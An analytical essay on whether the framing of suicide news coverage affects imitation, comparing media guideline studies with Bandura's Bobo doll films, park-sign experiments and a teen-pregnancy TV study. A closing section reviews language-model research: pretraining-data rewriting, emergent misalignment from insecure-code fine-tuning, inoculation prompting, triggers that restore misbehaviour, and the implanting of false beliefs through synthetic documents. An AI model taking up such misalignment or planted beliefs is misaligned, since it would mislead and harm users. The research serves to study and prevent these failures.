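In 2014 Canadian journalists published a guide of their own, called *Mindset*. It dismissed concerns about imitation and suggested that journalists "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". More articles then described the method in detail, gave simplistic reasons for the suicide or presented suicide as inevitable. Suicide researchers responded in 2015 with a campaign of forums, conference sessions and informal talks with journalists. The two sides gradually came together, and a *Mindset* author helped write the psychiatric association's new guidelines in 2018.

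Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, evaluated these efforts with a random sample of 900 articles from major publications in the Toronto area, half from the six years before the campaign and half from the six years after it began. The main comparison leaves out the first three years of the campaign, when most of its activities took place.

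| Feature | Before (450 articles) | After (218 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Focuses on a particular person's death or suicidality | 78.2% | 34.4% |
| Mentions the method in the text | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Describes the method in detail | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Shows a photograph of the person who died | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| Gives simplistic reasons for the suicide | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| Glorifies or romanticises suicide | 0.9% | 0.9% |
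| Lists community resources | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Contains a message of hope | 4.2% | 11.0% |

Many features of the coverage improved a great deal, but much of the improvement probably came from a change in subject. Articles about a particular person became far less common, while articles about research and public policy became more common. A story about prevention policy usually has no method to mention and no dead person to show. The share of all articles that mentioned a method fell from 53% to 18%. If only articles about a particular person mentioned one, the share of those articles that did so fell from 67% to 52%, and most of the overall fall would come from the choice of stories.

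Framing did not clearly improve. Simplistic explanations more than doubled, and glorification was rare throughout. The coding may also have changed over time. Coders recorded a detailed description in 54 of the 237 articles that mentioned a method before the campaign, and in 37 of 39 afterwards. Such an abrupt change seems more likely to come from the coding than from journalism.

After adjustment for other influences, the Toronto area averaged 62 suicides a month in the later period, compared with 70 before it. Using a time-series model that allowed for population, prices and unemployment, the researchers estimated a fall of 5.4 suicides a month (confidence interval from about 12 fewer to one more), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They found no change when they counted from the start of the campaign in 2015.

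This is weak evidence in either direction. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14%, far more than guidelines could plausibly achieve. The later period also includes the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the study's model, higher unemployment went with fewer suicides, contrary to expectation, probably because unemployment jumped in 2020 while suicides fell. The pandemic may therefore explain some of the decline.

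Sinyor and colleagues suggest that suicides did not fall further because newspapers still printed so few stories of survival. Of 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021, 55% were mainly about a death or an attempt and only 3.6% were about someone who survived. The researchers call stories of hope the "active ingredient" in preventing suicide. They base this partly on the studies of Logic's song and of American tweets, whose evidence for fewer suicides is fragile. The claim also fits poorly with what happened in Vienna, where suicides fell when newspapers stopped reporting them.

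### Training journalists in Germany

A German study not included in the meta-analysis had the advantage of a comparison group. In 2019 Arendt and colleagues invited 63 newsrooms to online training built around a short video, and 22 accepted. The researchers then analysed 4,015 articles from December 2018 to March 2020.

Across all 63 newsrooms, the number of articles that gave the method or the place fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But newsrooms that took part in the training improved no more than those that declined it, so there is little reason to credit the training. Stories of recovery remained at about 3% of articles.

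The researchers also report that training reduced the number of days with extreme amounts of harmful coverage. Participating newsrooms had four such days before the training and four after it, while the other newsrooms had nine before and 15 after. The reported p-value of 0.019 comes from a test for paired observations, but these observations are not paired. A standard test of the same four numbers gives a p-value of about 0.7.

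They compared suicides in the five German states that had participating local newspapers with suicides in the other 11 states, and tentatively estimate that the training prevented 17 suicides in a year. That figure appears to be the difference for the twelfth month alone. Summed over the year, the same model gives about 42, while another of their analyses gives 32 a month. A short video could hardly have prevented 32 suicides a month, so something else probably affected the two groups of states differently. The training also could not have prevented deaths through better articles if the participating newspapers improved no more than the others.

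### Printing fewer reports

A government can also restrict reports of suicide instead of asking journalists to write them differently. Guyana is apparently the only country with such a restriction in force, according to *Impact of media interventions on the quality and quantity of suicide media* (Shaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2025). The study compares how different interventions affected the number and quality of suicide reports in Guyana's newspapers from 2013 to 2023. Guyana also released reporting guidelines in 2021, after a one-day workshop with the editors of all the major media companies.

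A restriction reduces exposure however journalists write, while guidelines mostly change the content of reports that readers will still see. Guyana has tried both, which makes it a good place to compare them, but nobody can yet tell from its experience whether suppressing reports prevents more deaths than rewriting them. Shaw and colleagues measured what newspapers printed, and the meta-analysis has no data on suicides from Guyana.

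The number of reports can matter more than their average quality. Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting*, compared 150 articles from Canadian broadsheets with 150 from Israeli tabloids, published while both countries were trying to improve suicide reporting. Most features of the reporting improved in both countries. Over the whole period, 65% of the Israeli articles mentioned a suicide method, compared with 25% of the Canadian ones.

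But the two Israeli newspapers together printed only 30 to 51 articles about suicide a year, while five Canadian outlets printed 3,065 in two years. Sinyor and colleagues estimate that a regular reader of one Israeli newspaper would see 10 to 15 articles a year that mention a method, and a reader of one Canadian newspaper about 150. The Canadian figure seems to count two years of articles as one, so about 75 would be closer. The Canadian reader would still see at least five times as many, although the Canadian newspaper is more careful. The percentage of articles that follow each rule doesn't show this difference, and some evaluations report only that.

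In their guidelines, Tomandl and colleagues reject a ban on reporting suicide because it would make the subject taboo. They compare suicide with cancer, where newspapers report on treatments and recoveries as well as deaths. They nevertheless advise editors to weigh the risk of each report against the public's need to know, and to leave it out if in doubt. This advice is closer to what Vienna's newspapers did than to a rule about wording, and it leaves editors free to cover prevention and recovery. A ban on newspaper reports would also not cover social media, where many people would learn of a celebrity's death anyway.

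### How far newsrooms comply

Many newsrooms still break the guidelines. *Online media reporting of suicides* (Utterson, Daoud and Dutta, 2017) found 229 British online reports in one month, 199 of which broke at least one of the Samaritans' guidelines. The most common failures were leaving out sources of support, giving too much detail about the method and speculating about what had triggered the suicide. Local outlets generally did better than national ones. However, this count treats all breaches alike, and an article that only lacks a helpline number is probably much less harmful than one that describes a method.

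*Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines for the Suicide Deaths* (2019) examined how ten US newspapers covered the deaths of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain. None had high compliance, and they rarely or never followed six of the 14 guidelines. Reports on Bourdain followed the guidelines more closely than those on Spade a few days earlier, perhaps because editors had seen criticism of the first reports. If so, public criticism changed coverage within days, much faster than most guidelines have.

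Canadian newspapers followed the guidelines much more closely after Robin Williams's death, when 85% of articles followed at least 70% of them. Suicides in Canada still rose, although they might have risen more if the reporting had been worse.

India's press council adopted the WHO guidelines in 2019. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* compared 1,681 articles from nine daily newspapers in Tamil Nadu in 2016 with 512 from 2023 and found only small improvements in reporting.

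Most of these studies covered a short period or a sample of articles because people had to read each one. Automated monitoring could cover far more. In *Assessing patterns of nonadherence with reporting guidelines for articles relating to suicide*, Sweeney, Ennis and colleagues worked with the media programme of the Irish organisation Shine, using data science to look for patterns in how national media break the guidelines. Automated monitoring of every article could track the number of harmful reports as well as their share of the total.

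Software would probably detect a named method more easily than a harmful frame, since human coders do. The German coders' agreement was 0.93 on whether an article gave the method and 0.74 on whether it told a story of recovery, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Canadian data for the comparison with Israel, agreement was lowest, at 0.73, on whether an article gave simplistic reasons for suicide. The 2024 Canadian evaluation had to drop statements approving of suicide from its analysis because coders could no longer agree reliably on what counted as approval.

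## Whether this is the strongest human evidence that framing governs imitation

Suicide reporting is a natural example for anyone who thinks that people copy what they read because of how a writer tells it. As an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People imitate publicised suicides.
2. Reports that present suicide differently have different effects.
3. Exposure, method information and story selection do not explain those differences.
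4. Therefore framing governs imitation.

### Testing the premises

People probably do imitate the suicides of celebrities, and grief probably doesn't explain the extra deaths. The evidence that people imitate suicides by those who aren't famous is much weaker, and the best of it comes from the Vienna subway. If most reports prompt no imitation, their framing can't be governing it.

The second premise is ambiguous because "present" can be read broadly or narrowly. Read broadly, it covers the page, the headline, the details and even the choice of subject, and reports that differ in all of these probably do differ in their effects. Read narrowly, it covers only the wording and the causes and meaning given to a death, and the Austrian and Toronto studies found little that was consistent about these. The argument sounds convincing if a reader accepts the premise in the broad sense and then takes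 the conclusion in the narrow one.

The third premise is the weakest. To support it, researchers would need to compare reports that framed the same death differently but gave it the same space and details, and no study of suicide deaths has done this. In Vienna the number of reports fell sharply, and in the American youth clusters the stories' prominence and level of detail differed together. The Toronto study compared narratives about different events.

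A few experiments did hold most of these things constant, but they provide little support for the premise. The two versions of the interview with a prevention expert did not differ in their effect on suicidal ideation, and the trial of German words for suicide measured only attitudes. These trials were too small, and the changes they tested too slight, to rule out an effect of framing on suicide.

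Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong, because they would show only that framing has some influence on imitation. "Governs" suggests that good framing can prevent most imitation, but suicides rose in Canada after Robin Williams's death even though most articles there followed most of the guidelines.

### What else could explain the differences

Four other explanations compete with framing, and each makes its own predictions.

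| Explanation | What it predicts | Findings it can explain | Findings it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More coverage | Suicides rise with the number and prominence of reports, whatever their wording | Larger rises after longer front-page coverage; the fall on the Vienna subway; the two broadcasts of the German drama | Lower suicidal ideation just after people read a recovery story |
| More method information | The extra deaths involve the reported method | The rise after Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain died, almost all of it by one method | The rise after *13 Reasons Why*, mostly by a method the series did not show |
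| A more admired person | Larger rises after the deaths of well-loved people, whatever the wording | Larger rises after entertainers' deaths; fewer suicides after unfavourable descriptions in Toronto | The fall on the Vienna subway, where most of the dead were presumably not famous |
| A different event | Stories of survival do less harm than stories of death, but two framings of one death have the same effect | The Austrian result for suicidal thoughts; the contrast between Logic's song and *13 Reasons Why* | More suicides after headlines that gave the method, where these reported deaths like the others |

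None of the four explanations accounts for everything alone, but they can apply together. A celebrity's death gets more coverage, the coverage includes more details, and the person who died is more admired. Together, the four explanations account for nearly every difference in suicide deaths, even if framing has no effect.

A mixture of four explanations is flexible enough to fit almost any result, as a defender of framing could fairly object, so it shouldn't be treated as proven either. But the third premise is that these other influences have been ruled out, and anyone who defends that premise has to show that they have been.

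Admiration is the hardest of the four to separate from framing, because a journalist can make someone look more admirable. An obituary can do this by dwelling on a singer's genius and calling the death a release, but the singer's fans already admired the singer. To separate the two, researchers could compare places where newspapers wrote differently about the same person, allowing for the person's existing popularity in each place. The comparison between Britain and North America after Williams's death came closest, but nobody had measured the quality of the British coverage.

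Three findings still fit framing better than the rival explanations: the effect of the word *Freitod* on attitudes, the rises in suicides in Toronto after articles that called suicide inevitable, and the higher suicide rates in countries whose newspapers presented suicide as more acceptable. Only the first comes from a randomised experiment. The other two concern deaths, but the Toronto finding is based on 44 articles and the comparison between countries on six countries.

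### Children and the Bobo doll

Some studies of other kinds of imitation have cleaner designs. In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura published an experiment in which young children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, a large inflatable clown. Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes three versions of the film. In one, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" and gave them sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called the attacker a bully and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, the attack had no consequences.

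When the children could then play freely with a doll, those who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacker's acts. But when the experimenters offered every child stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, the difference between the groups disappeared. The usual interpretation, given in UTEP's teaching page *Albert Bandura*, is that all the children had learned the acts equally well and the punishment had only discouraged some from performing them.

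This design tests the effect of framing much better than the suicide studies do. Every child saw the same attack, so the groups had the same exposure and the same information about how to carry it out. The experimenters could also count what the children did instead of asking how they felt.

The second stage also supports distinguishing framing from method information. If suicide works similarly, someone who read a disapproving report might still remember the method in a crisis months later, when the discouragement had worn off.

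Adams (1971), in *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories*, found a similar pattern with 36 kindergarten children. Half first earned trinkets and praise for copying an experimenter, and half copied without reward. All then watched a man attack a Bobo doll on television. In free play, the previously rewarded children were more aggressive. Once Adams offered everyone pictures and juice for reproducing the attack, the two groups no longer differed significantly. But with 18 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. It supports the distinction between learning and performing, but it doesn't test framing, because the groups differed in their earlier experience and saw the same film.

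Accounts of Bandura's experiment disagree about how much children imitated the attacker who met no consequences. UTEP groups the children who saw that film with those who saw the attacker rewarded, since both imitated more than the children who saw him punished. Adams says significantly more children imitated the rewarded attacker than the one who met no consequences. If a neutral ending prompts as much imitation as an approving one, journalists would need to show something bad about the act, not just avoid praising it. Removing approval from a report should reduce imitation if approval adds to it.

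There are several reasons not to apply the result directly to suicide. Bandura reports that the effect came mostly from the girls, so the ending may have made little difference to the boys. The ending also changed more than how the attack looked, because it added a scene in which an adult punished someone, and the children could learn from this what might happen to them if they hit the doll. Psychology of Learning likewise describes the effect as an expectation of similar consequences. A newspaper cannot threaten its readers with anything comparable, and can at most describe the grief of the people left behind.

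The setting was also artificial. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, describe children alone among strange adults who seemed to have great authority, and suggest that some of them did what they thought the adults expected. They have no data for their wider psychoanalytic theory, but this point is plausible. A child left with a Bobo doll shortly after watching someone hit one could reasonably conclude that the doll is there to be hit. Seeing that person punished would remove that impression.

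### Signs in a national park

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, and the park put up signs saying so, hoping to shame people into leaving the wood alone. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that these signs made theft seem normal. They distinguish a descriptive norm, what people commonly do, from an injunctive norm, what people approve or disapprove of.

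To test the idea, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and put one of four signs at the start of each. They rotated the signs between paths and times of day, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. Over five weeks, 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it. The numbers of missing pieces below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Message on the sign | Pieces placed | Pieces taken | Theft |
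|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |

Theft was nearly five times as common with the sign about past thieves as with the plain request not to take wood. This is an impressive difference in real behaviour, among people who did not know they were being studied.

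However, the result depends on only 55 stolen pieces, and the statistical tests treat each piece as independent, though some visitors probably took more than one. By a rough calculation, the difference between the best and worst signs has a p-value of about 0.001 if every piece had a different thief, and about 0.02 if thieves typically took two each, which is still reasonably good evidence. If they typically took three, the difference would no longer be significant.

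The best and worst signs also differ in more than framing, since one makes a request and the other reports what people have done. The two signs about past visitors are a much closer parallel to two reports of one event, because they present the same facts in different ways. Cialdini and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of visitors take wood, but the park has about a million visitors a year, so many people have taken wood even though the vast majority have not. Theft was 7.92% with the sign about those who had taken wood and 5.00% with the sign about those who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The data are compatible with anything from slightly less theft with the sign about thieves to about seven percentage points more.

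The requests "Please don't remove" and "please leave" ask for the same thing, but their results did differ significantly, at 1.67% and 5.33%. That difference can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the pictures on the signs also differed. One showed a visitor stealing wood, with a red circle and bar over the hand, and the other showed a visitor taking a photograph. The signs also made requests rather than telling stories about someone else's act, so the difference is evidence about persuasion more than about imitation.

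Cialdini and colleagues write that the message about past thieves was the most likely to increase theft, but they report no results for paths without a sign, so the comparison shows only that this message worked worse than the others. Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs* describes a similar study by Winter that did include paths without signs. It took place in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks in California, where hikers were damaging vegetation by leaving the trails. 5% of hikers left the trail when a sign asked them not to, 18.7% when a sign said that many past visitors had left it, and 30.9% when there was no sign.

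In California, then, even the worse message was much better than no message. Suicide reporting may well be different, because hikers will walk the trail whatever the sign says, whereas many readers would not have thought about suicide that day without the report. But the example shows why an editor cannot use a comparison of two framings to decide whether to publish.

Park officials in Arizona kept their old signs after visitors told rangers that learning about the scale of the theft would make them less likely to steal. The experiment suggests that these visitors were wrong about what influences people, perhaps including themselves. This is a reason to be careful with trials of suicide stories, which usually rely on what people report about their own thoughts and intentions, even if wood theft and suicidal thoughts have little else in common.

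Cialdini and colleagues also describe a suicide prevention programme in New Jersey that told teenagers that an alarming number of young people die by suicide. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their own problems. This result resembles the effect of the sign about past thieves, and it gives some support to WHO's advice against calling suicide an epidemic. However, the measured outcome was again an attitude rather than behaviour, and the programme included much more than that one statistic.

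### A series about teenage mothers

The third comparison concerns a serious outcome in a whole population. In June 2009 the American channel MTV began to show *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that follows teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, concluded that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next 18 months, although some people might have expected it to make teenage pregnancy seem glamorous. That reduction would be about a quarter of the total fall in American teenage births during the period.

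They compared local television markets rather than viewers with non-viewers, because teenagers who chose to watch might already have had different plans. Areas where young people had watched a lot of MTV before the series existed were likely to have more viewers of the new series, and teenage births fell more in those areas after June 2009. If births would otherwise have followed parallel paths in areas with high and low MTV viewing, the series is a good explanation for the gap.

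Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) argue in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* that the paths were not parallel. Between 2005 and 2010, teenage births fell by an average of 6.3% a year among Hispanic teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 1.9% among white teenagers. In the quarter of markets with the highest MTV ratings, 20.3% of women and girls were Black, compared with 7.6% in the quarter with the lowest. Births could therefore have fallen faster in high-MTV areas even if the series had no effect.

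When Jaeger and colleagues allowed birth trends to vary with each market's ethnic composition, the estimated effect shrank to about a third of the original. When they also allowed trends to vary with unemployment, it shrank to about a tenth and was no longer significant. They also reran the analysis as if the series had started earlier, and found an apparent effect years before the first episode.

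Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, had already answered an earlier version of this critique. They noted that their critics had reproduced every result in the original paper. They accepted that trends diverged earlier but saw no divergence between 2005 and 2010, the years they had studied. They ran their own test on those years with a false starting date at the beginning of 2008 and found no statistically significant effect. They also argued that births dropped abruptly in high-MTV areas just when the series began, which a gradual trend would not explain.

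The test with the false date could not rule out a false effect as large as the one estimated for the real date. Its estimate was −1.3 with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4.6 to 2.0. The estimate for the real date, −3.6, is well within that range. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, a paper prompted by this dispute, Kahn-Lang and Lang warn against assuming that trends were the same because a test failed to find a difference. They add that parallel trends before an event do not guarantee parallel trends after it.

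Researchers also dispute how the series might have worked. Kearney and Levine pointed to internet searches and tweets that suggested greater interest in contraception and abortion. In a separate paper, *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that the association was insignificant or negative once they included periods without new episodes. Kearney and Levine had called this part of their work secondary, so its failure does not settle whether the series affected births. The dependence on ethnic composition is a much bigger problem, and the effect on births now looks doubtful.

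Even an undisputed result would provide little evidence about framing, because everyone who watched saw the same series and the study compares areas with more and fewer viewers. It would show that depicting a behaviour can make it less common, as the creators of *13 Reasons Why* hoped their explicit scene would do, and so count against the idea that exposure always encourages imitation. Researchers would need a second series that presented the same pregnancies as enviable to learn whether the unglamorous treatment made the difference.

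### Ranking the cases

Suicide research has two rows in the table because the studies that count deaths and the experiments on readers have opposite strengths. A rank of 1 is the best. The design ranks reflect how well each body of evidence shows cause and effect, and the framing ranks reflect how little varied besides the framing.

| Evidence | Seriousness of the behaviour | Causal design | Purity of framing |
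|---|---|---|---|
| Media coverage and suicide deaths | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Experiments with suicide stories | No behaviour measured | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Bandura's films | 4 | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| Signs in the national park | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *16 and Pregnant* | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Some of these rankings are debatable. The experiments with suicide stories rank first for framing because of the trial that changed a single German word, though most of the others changed far more. Bandura's films rank below the park signs because a punishment is an additional event, but someone who counts consequences as part of framing could reverse that order. The studies of suicide deaths rank above *16 and Pregnant* because researchers have found rises after many deaths in several countries, while the television study depends on one series and one starting date.

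One argument for ranking suicide reporting first is the seriousness of the act. It takes little to make a child hit an inflatable clown, and a tourist who pockets a stone risks almost nothing. People have very strong reasons not to imitate a suicide, yet some apparently do after ordinary exposure to real media. The two kinds of suicide research are also complementary, with one showing that publicity can lead to deaths and the other that wording can change how acceptable readers find suicide. If normalisation contributes to imitation, it would be surprising if wording made no difference. A defender of this ranking could add that experiments with toys or signs cannot show what happens when the stakes are this high.

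However, suicide research comes first on all three scales only if different studies are combined, because no single study both measured deaths and came close to isolating framing. Combining them means assuming that a small change in attitude, measured minutes after reading, carries over to a rare and extreme act. Bandura and Cialdini, by contrast, each compared different presentations and counted what people did.

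The arguments against ranking suicide reporting first are stronger. Of these examples, Bandura's experiment is the best evidence that framing governs imitation, because the children saw an identical act, the ending changed how many of them copied it, and the second stage showed that they had all learned it. But it supports only the much weaker claim that perceived consequences influence whether young children imitate a trivial act. Suicide reporting is the best evidence for a different claim, that publicity can lead people to imitate even an act that ends their lives.

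Better use of existing data could change this order. If careful framing halved the 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's death, researchers would need about 40 deaths with carefully framed coverage and 40 with badly framed coverage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a country with 1,000 suicides a month and a true effect that typically varies by ten percentage points from one celebrity to another. The Japanese study already covers 109 celebrity deaths, but its average rise was only 5%, so any difference would probably be smaller and harder to detect. Somebody would have to grade the old newspaper reports for framing, separately from their number, prominence and detail, without knowing how many suicides followed.

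## Rewriting harmful training text for language models

Developers of language models have options similar to a newspaper editor's when handling harmful text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text praises violence, gives dangerous instructions or encourages self-harm. Developers can delete it or rewrite it to explain or criticise the harm. Researchers call such rewriting recontextualisation.

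Deleting harmful text is simpler than rewriting it, but deletion also removes history, medicine and news, and may leave a model unable to recognise harm or respond to it sensibly. Rewriting is meant to keep the subject but remove what makes the text harmful. This makes sense only if how a text presents harm affects what a model learns, which is close to the claim about framing in suicide reports. The effect of framing is much easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can train the same model on two versions of a text without putting any reader at risk.

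### Scoring and rewriting the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a pipeline that rewrites harmful web pages on a very large scale. They first had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, score a sample of pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). They used these scores to test and train cheaper classifiers. Two of the classifiers scored the rest of the pages, and each page got the higher of its two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

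A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Randomly chosen prompts called for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. The prompts also required the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why they are sensitive and make every sentence safe even out of context. This produced more than 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of rewritten text.

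The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then had a model turn those dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education. They also tested leaving unsafe passages unchanged and inserting a special tag at random points as a warning.

One of their examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that lynchings are "a very painful part of our history" and connects them with racism. The published part of the conversation leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs, although the model was told to keep every idea. Like the rewritten news item about the baker, this version changes the details, the wording and the explanation at once.

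### Separating rewriting from filtering and refusals

To find out which steps mattered, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different mixtures of text. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further training on school maths problems, which tends to undo some of the safety training. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this further training. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

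| Pretraining text | Attack success | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Deleting everything that scored above 0 made the model slightly more likely to help with harmful requests, and adding the rewritten pages more than reversed this increase. Maini and colleagues conclude that models need careful exposure to harmful text, because a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

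This is a reasonable interpretation, but the filter was very strict. Under the scoring rules, a page can get 1 point for the word "damn" and 3 for a brief mention of self-harm. Few developers would delete all such pages. The published comparisons do not include a more realistic alternative, which is to delete only pages that score 4 or 5 and leave the rest unchanged. The rewritten pages might have helped only because they brought back ordinary subjects that the filter had removed, in which case the original pages could have worked just as well.

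The comparison with unfiltered text is more relevant to developers, and rewriting's advantage in that comparison is only about five percentage points. The researchers removed the worst pages and rewrote the milder ones, so that difference reflects both changes.

Moral education brought the smallest gain in Maini and colleagues' figures, at 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although they write that it brought the largest. It may have added less because it came last, when there was less left to improve.

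The results also do not show that rewriting preserves knowledge better than deletion. Scores on TriviaQA were lower with the rewritten pages than without them, while the average over nine tests of general ability rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.5%. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Anyone who rewrites text to keep facts should still check that the new version contains them.

### Reports about harm and harmful text

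A rewriting pipeline can also go wrong at the scoring stage. Under the rules Maini and colleagues used, a careful news report that briefly mentions a suicide would probably get the same score as a careless one. Some of the classifiers they tried also made strange mistakes. One gave a score of 4 to an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade, partly for a "suggestion of self-harm".

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate "topical" text, which discusses harm, from "toxic" text, which promotes it. For example, a page that explains suicide prevention is topical, while a page that romanticises suicide is toxic. They had GPT-4o classify three million pages from three large collections of web text. In one of these, FineWeb, 3.9% of pages were toxic and 10.6% were topical. A filter that removed both kinds because it could not tell them apart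 would delete almost four times as many pages as one that removed only toxic pages.

This distinction is hard even for a classifier designed to make it. In a test set labelled by experts by hand, only 12 pages were toxic in the category that includes suicide, eating disorders and addiction. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o flagged 17 pages in this category, ten of them correctly. On this evidence, about four in ten flagged pages would be flagged wrongly, though the rate is very uncertain with so few pages.

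Mendu and colleagues then trained a smaller and cheaper classifier on GPT-4o's labels. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a harmful incident without justifying it. The classifier seemed more accurate on self-harm, but the researchers measured its accuracy against GPT-4o's labels, so the mistakes it copied from GPT-4o counted as correct.

These errors matter less if developers rewrite the flagged pages instead of deleting them, but a small model could easily make a good article on suicide prevention worse by rewriting it as a chat between two schoolchildren.

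### The same examples in a different context

Some experiments keep the harmful examples and change only their context. Most use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows pretraining. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that models fine-tuned to give users insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing anti-human views. In a control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared.

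The control is a cleaner test than rewriting whole web pages, because the code stayed the same. But the new request also changes what the assistant is doing, from sabotaging someone by secretly giving them unsafe code to helping a teacher by providing an example. The experiment therefore changes the event as well as its presentation, much as the punishment did in Bandura's films.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) generalised the idea by adding an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then removing it when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. Models trained on insecure code with the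 instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed far less of the broader misbehaviour.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the code's flaws had no effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, accordingly recommends choosing the instruction that best produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training.

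Changing the context limited how far the behaviour spread, but the models still learned the specific skill, as Bandura's children had learned the attack on the doll. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with these instructions continued to write insecure code, and so did models trained on the educational requests.

The broader misbehaviour can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction and then tested it with other instructions. Some instructions connected with insecure code led to misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that even a negated instruction, such as one telling the model that it is not malicious, can trigger the unwanted behaviour, apparently because the shared words matter more than the "not".

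*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, September 2026) moved the context into an earlier stage of training. Its training documents describe AI systems that misbehave only in a special research setting, marked by an invented word. A typical document contains a piece of dangerous medical advice, followed by a researcher's note on why it is dangerous and why the AI gave it. This is close to recontextualisation, because the harmful passage stays and the surrounding text explains the harm.

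The team trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with the invented word in the instructions, and tested it without the word. On questions unrelated to the advice, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 17%, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same instructions but not trained on the documents. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the rates were 21% and 49%.

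The documents clearly had an effect, but the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Instructions similar to those used in training also brought back some of the misbehaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, did better on questions about risky advice and about as well on the others.

### Text that carries a warning

A warning or correction is an obvious addition to a news report. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on language models in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F. The model then repeated the claim in ordinary answers and used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

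In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which parts were false. Neither notice had much effect on what the model learned from the rest of the text during training, unless the claim was absurd, such as a wrong law of gravity. But when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it identified them as false.

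Putting the false claim into conversations and instructing the model to pretend it was true did work. Once the instruction was gone, the model no longer treated the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the claim as part of a role. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document.

The apparent reliability of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, but this may not apply to denials. In small experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that telling models flatly that a document was false had little effect, but they learned less of its content when a credible expert denied it or the document carried a known fiction writer's name. This is weak evidence from one person, but a larger study could easily check it.

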